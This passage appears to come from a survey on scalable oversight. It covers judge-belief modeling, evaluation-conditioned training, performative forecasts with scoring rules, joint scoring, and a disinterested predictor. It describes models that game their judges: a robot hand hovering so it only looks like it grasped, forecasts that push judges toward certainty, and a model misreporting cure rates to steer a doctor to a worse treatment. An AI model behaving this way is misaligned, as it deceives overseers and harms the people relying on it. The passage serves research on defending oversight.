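In practice, Bob also can't write out in advance which of a vast number of questions he would overrule. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would overrule a given question, then reset him so that he can't adapt to earlier ones. Asking him a random sample of questions shows whether he overrules too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through much of the debate before it began.

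Nobody can measure ε directly on questions without an answer key. One suggestion in the comments was to raise ε until the method stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. That setting gives about as much protection as is possible while the method still makes progress, but developers may need more.

### Correcting for what the judge believed

Developers could try to work out what the judge believed, instead of limiting the harm from the judge's errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training then rewards the hand for hovering there. If developers knew that the viewer believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could infer that the viewer values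 grasping, and reward that.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, such as "grasped the ball" or "moved carefully". The viewer's feedback is

the sum over all features of (how strongly the viewer believes it is present × how much the viewer values it).

Suppose a viewer gives 5 points to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball and moved carefully. She might value grasping at 5 and care at 0, or grasping at 2 and care at 3. If she gives 3 points to another video, in which she believes the hand moved carefully but missed, developers can tell that she values grasping at 2 and care at 3. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the videos vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

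Nobody has a full list of the features people think in. Lang and Forré show that a richer model of a person's beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can, and they suggest building it from the internal features of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and the method corrects for mistaken beliefs about what the AI did, not for mistaken values. Developers still need to know when the hand has grasped the ball in order to reward real grasping.

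In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of its judge, then ask the trained model to answer as if for an ideal judge. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for approving wrong answers varied, and the label described how suggestible the judge was. When the researchers specified a judge who couldn't be swayed, the false approval rate was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels. In three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn the distinction.

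In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles. With accurate labels for the slant, it gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time when asked for an unbiased answer, up from 49.8% without labels. The original model, which wasn't trained on the slanted articles, did so 82.0% of the time. Both experiments also involved flaws that the researchers had introduced and could describe exactly, whereas developers can't write an accurate label for a bias they don't know a judge has.

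### Forecasts that make themselves true

The argument so far assumes that the prediction doesn't affect the judge's verdict, but it can if the judge sees it, as can happen when the trained model becomes the judge's assistant. Suppose an undecided judge adopts whatever probability the model gives. If the model predicts a 99% chance of approval, the judge approves 99% of the time, and the model's expected log score is −0.06. If it predicts 50%, its expected score is −0.69. The model therefore scores best by making the judge certain, whether of approval or of rejection. Hiding the forecasters' probabilities from Van Nostrand reduced this risk.

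Developers would normally prevent dishonest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score if they report what they believe. But as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, most work on these rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, p, and the chance of a run becomes

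p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table gives the expected log score for several forecasts. Higher is better, so −0.25 is the best score.

| Forecast | Chance of a run once readers have seen it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each accurate once published. A forecast of about 97% scores best, even though it is slightly wrong and makes a run nearly certain.

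For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to an accurate one, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. They proved that no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. They also showed that some kinds of training, including repeatedly fitting the model to the latest results, lead to accurate forecasts. In the bank example, though, a forecaster that starts at 50% would drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% would drift up to 90%. Both forecasts would end up accurate, but the bank would probably survive in only one of the two cases.

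Another option is to ask the model what would happen under each possible decision, but this creates a new incentive to misreport. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients, treatment B cures 25%, and a doctor chooses whichever has the better forecast. If the model forecasts both accurately, the doctor chooses A and the model's expected score is −0.69. If it instead forecasts that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B. This halves the patient's chance of a cure but raises the model's expected score to −0.56, because B's results are easier to predict.

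*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes having two models compete, with each one's score reduced by the other's. The doctor goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If a lying model forecasts that A cures 20% of patients and an honest one forecasts 50%, the doctor chooses A. The liar then scores −0.92 and the honest model −0.69, so the liar loses by 0.22. A model gains nothing by steering the doctor towards a predictable treatment, because that makes the forecast easier for both models.

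Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best action, assuming that both models know the true probabilities. In small experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulation that models had already learned. If the models are predicting a judge's verdict, competition removes the reward for influencing the judge but doesn't make the verdict true.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

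In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes from rewarding a model for the effects of its answers. Their predictor would learn from a fixed set of data and never from what happens after it gives an answer. Its target would be the probabilities that follow from its prior and that data. They call it disinterested because training does not reward it for bringing about particular outcomes through its predictions.

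The design also separates facts from claims. If a guard writes that the diamond is safe, the data record that the guard wrote this, not whether it is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as observed facts. The model has to explain why the guard wrote the sentence, and the explanations it considers must include that the diamond is safe and could also include a hacked camera. People can then ask for the probability that the diamond is safe, instead of asking what a guard would say.

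Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they do in training, and prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't give values for R or C, but R is expected to be tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C is expected to be modest because nothing in training rewards those errors.

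The argument also depends on a program, not yet written, that would separate facts from claims across all the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that the model will favor factual explanations because one fact can account for what many people say. They also assume that it will learn what a plain factual question means in areas where nearly all the data are claims. They say both assumptions need testing. The guarantee concerns harm as judged from the available data, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor.

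To deal with self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor work out what would happen if each possible answer were released. Separate code that people can inspect then chooses among the answers that would be accurate. They acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the diamond problem, because the model may hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

Friedl and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote this paper, say that their results also apply to a non-agentic design of this kind. A predictor with no goals can still learn to answer factual questions the way people would. The design avoids this only if training favours the factual explanation.

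### When there may be no fact to check

Whether a diamond is in a vault doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that a question like "Is this good art?" may be different, because the right answer could depend on who is answering. For such questions, an honest model might be right to predict that person's answer. Another commenter went further and doubted that there are any "real" answers apart from human ones.

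Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of an honest answer, but that copying people is clearly different from answering honestly, since people can be mistaken or manipulated. If intruders enter a data centre and erase the surveillance logs, "no one entered" is wrong even if every judge would say it. The commenter responded that "no one entered" could be a reasonable answer if the only visitor was an authorised employee and the question was about a security breach. This dispute is about what the question means, so more information about the building wouldn't settle it.

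*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* leaves open whether some actions are objectively good, and notes that developers can't train on objective goodness either way. They can aim instead for what people would conclude on reflection. Irving and Askell expect that individuals and cultures will still disagree about what is good even after reflection.

Suppose two judges hear the same arguments about a new railway line and agree that it would save each commuter ten minutes a day and destroy 200 homes. One approves it and the other doesn't, because they weigh the time saved against the homes lost differently. A model that predicts a 50% chance of approval from a randomly chosen judge is correct, but its prediction doesn't settle whether to build the railway. The model's developers would still have to decide which judge's verdict to predict or how to combine the two.

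Debate could even increase disagreement between judges. Irving and Askell suggest that it amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to reconsider may become less biased, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed may become more biased. As with market making, a judge's verdict may also depend on the order of the arguments, so even two judges with the same values might reach different answers.

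Bengio and colleagues take no position on whether moral claims can be true. Their predictor would record that a person said "torture is wrong", a fact everyone can accept. They offer no guarantee that the predictor would find the true answers to moral questions, if there are any.

Irving and Askell suggest that a system should recognise when the answer to a question depends on a disagreement between people. It could then choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people think further. They believe waiting is usually safe but admit it isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed, for example, has to swerve one way or the other.
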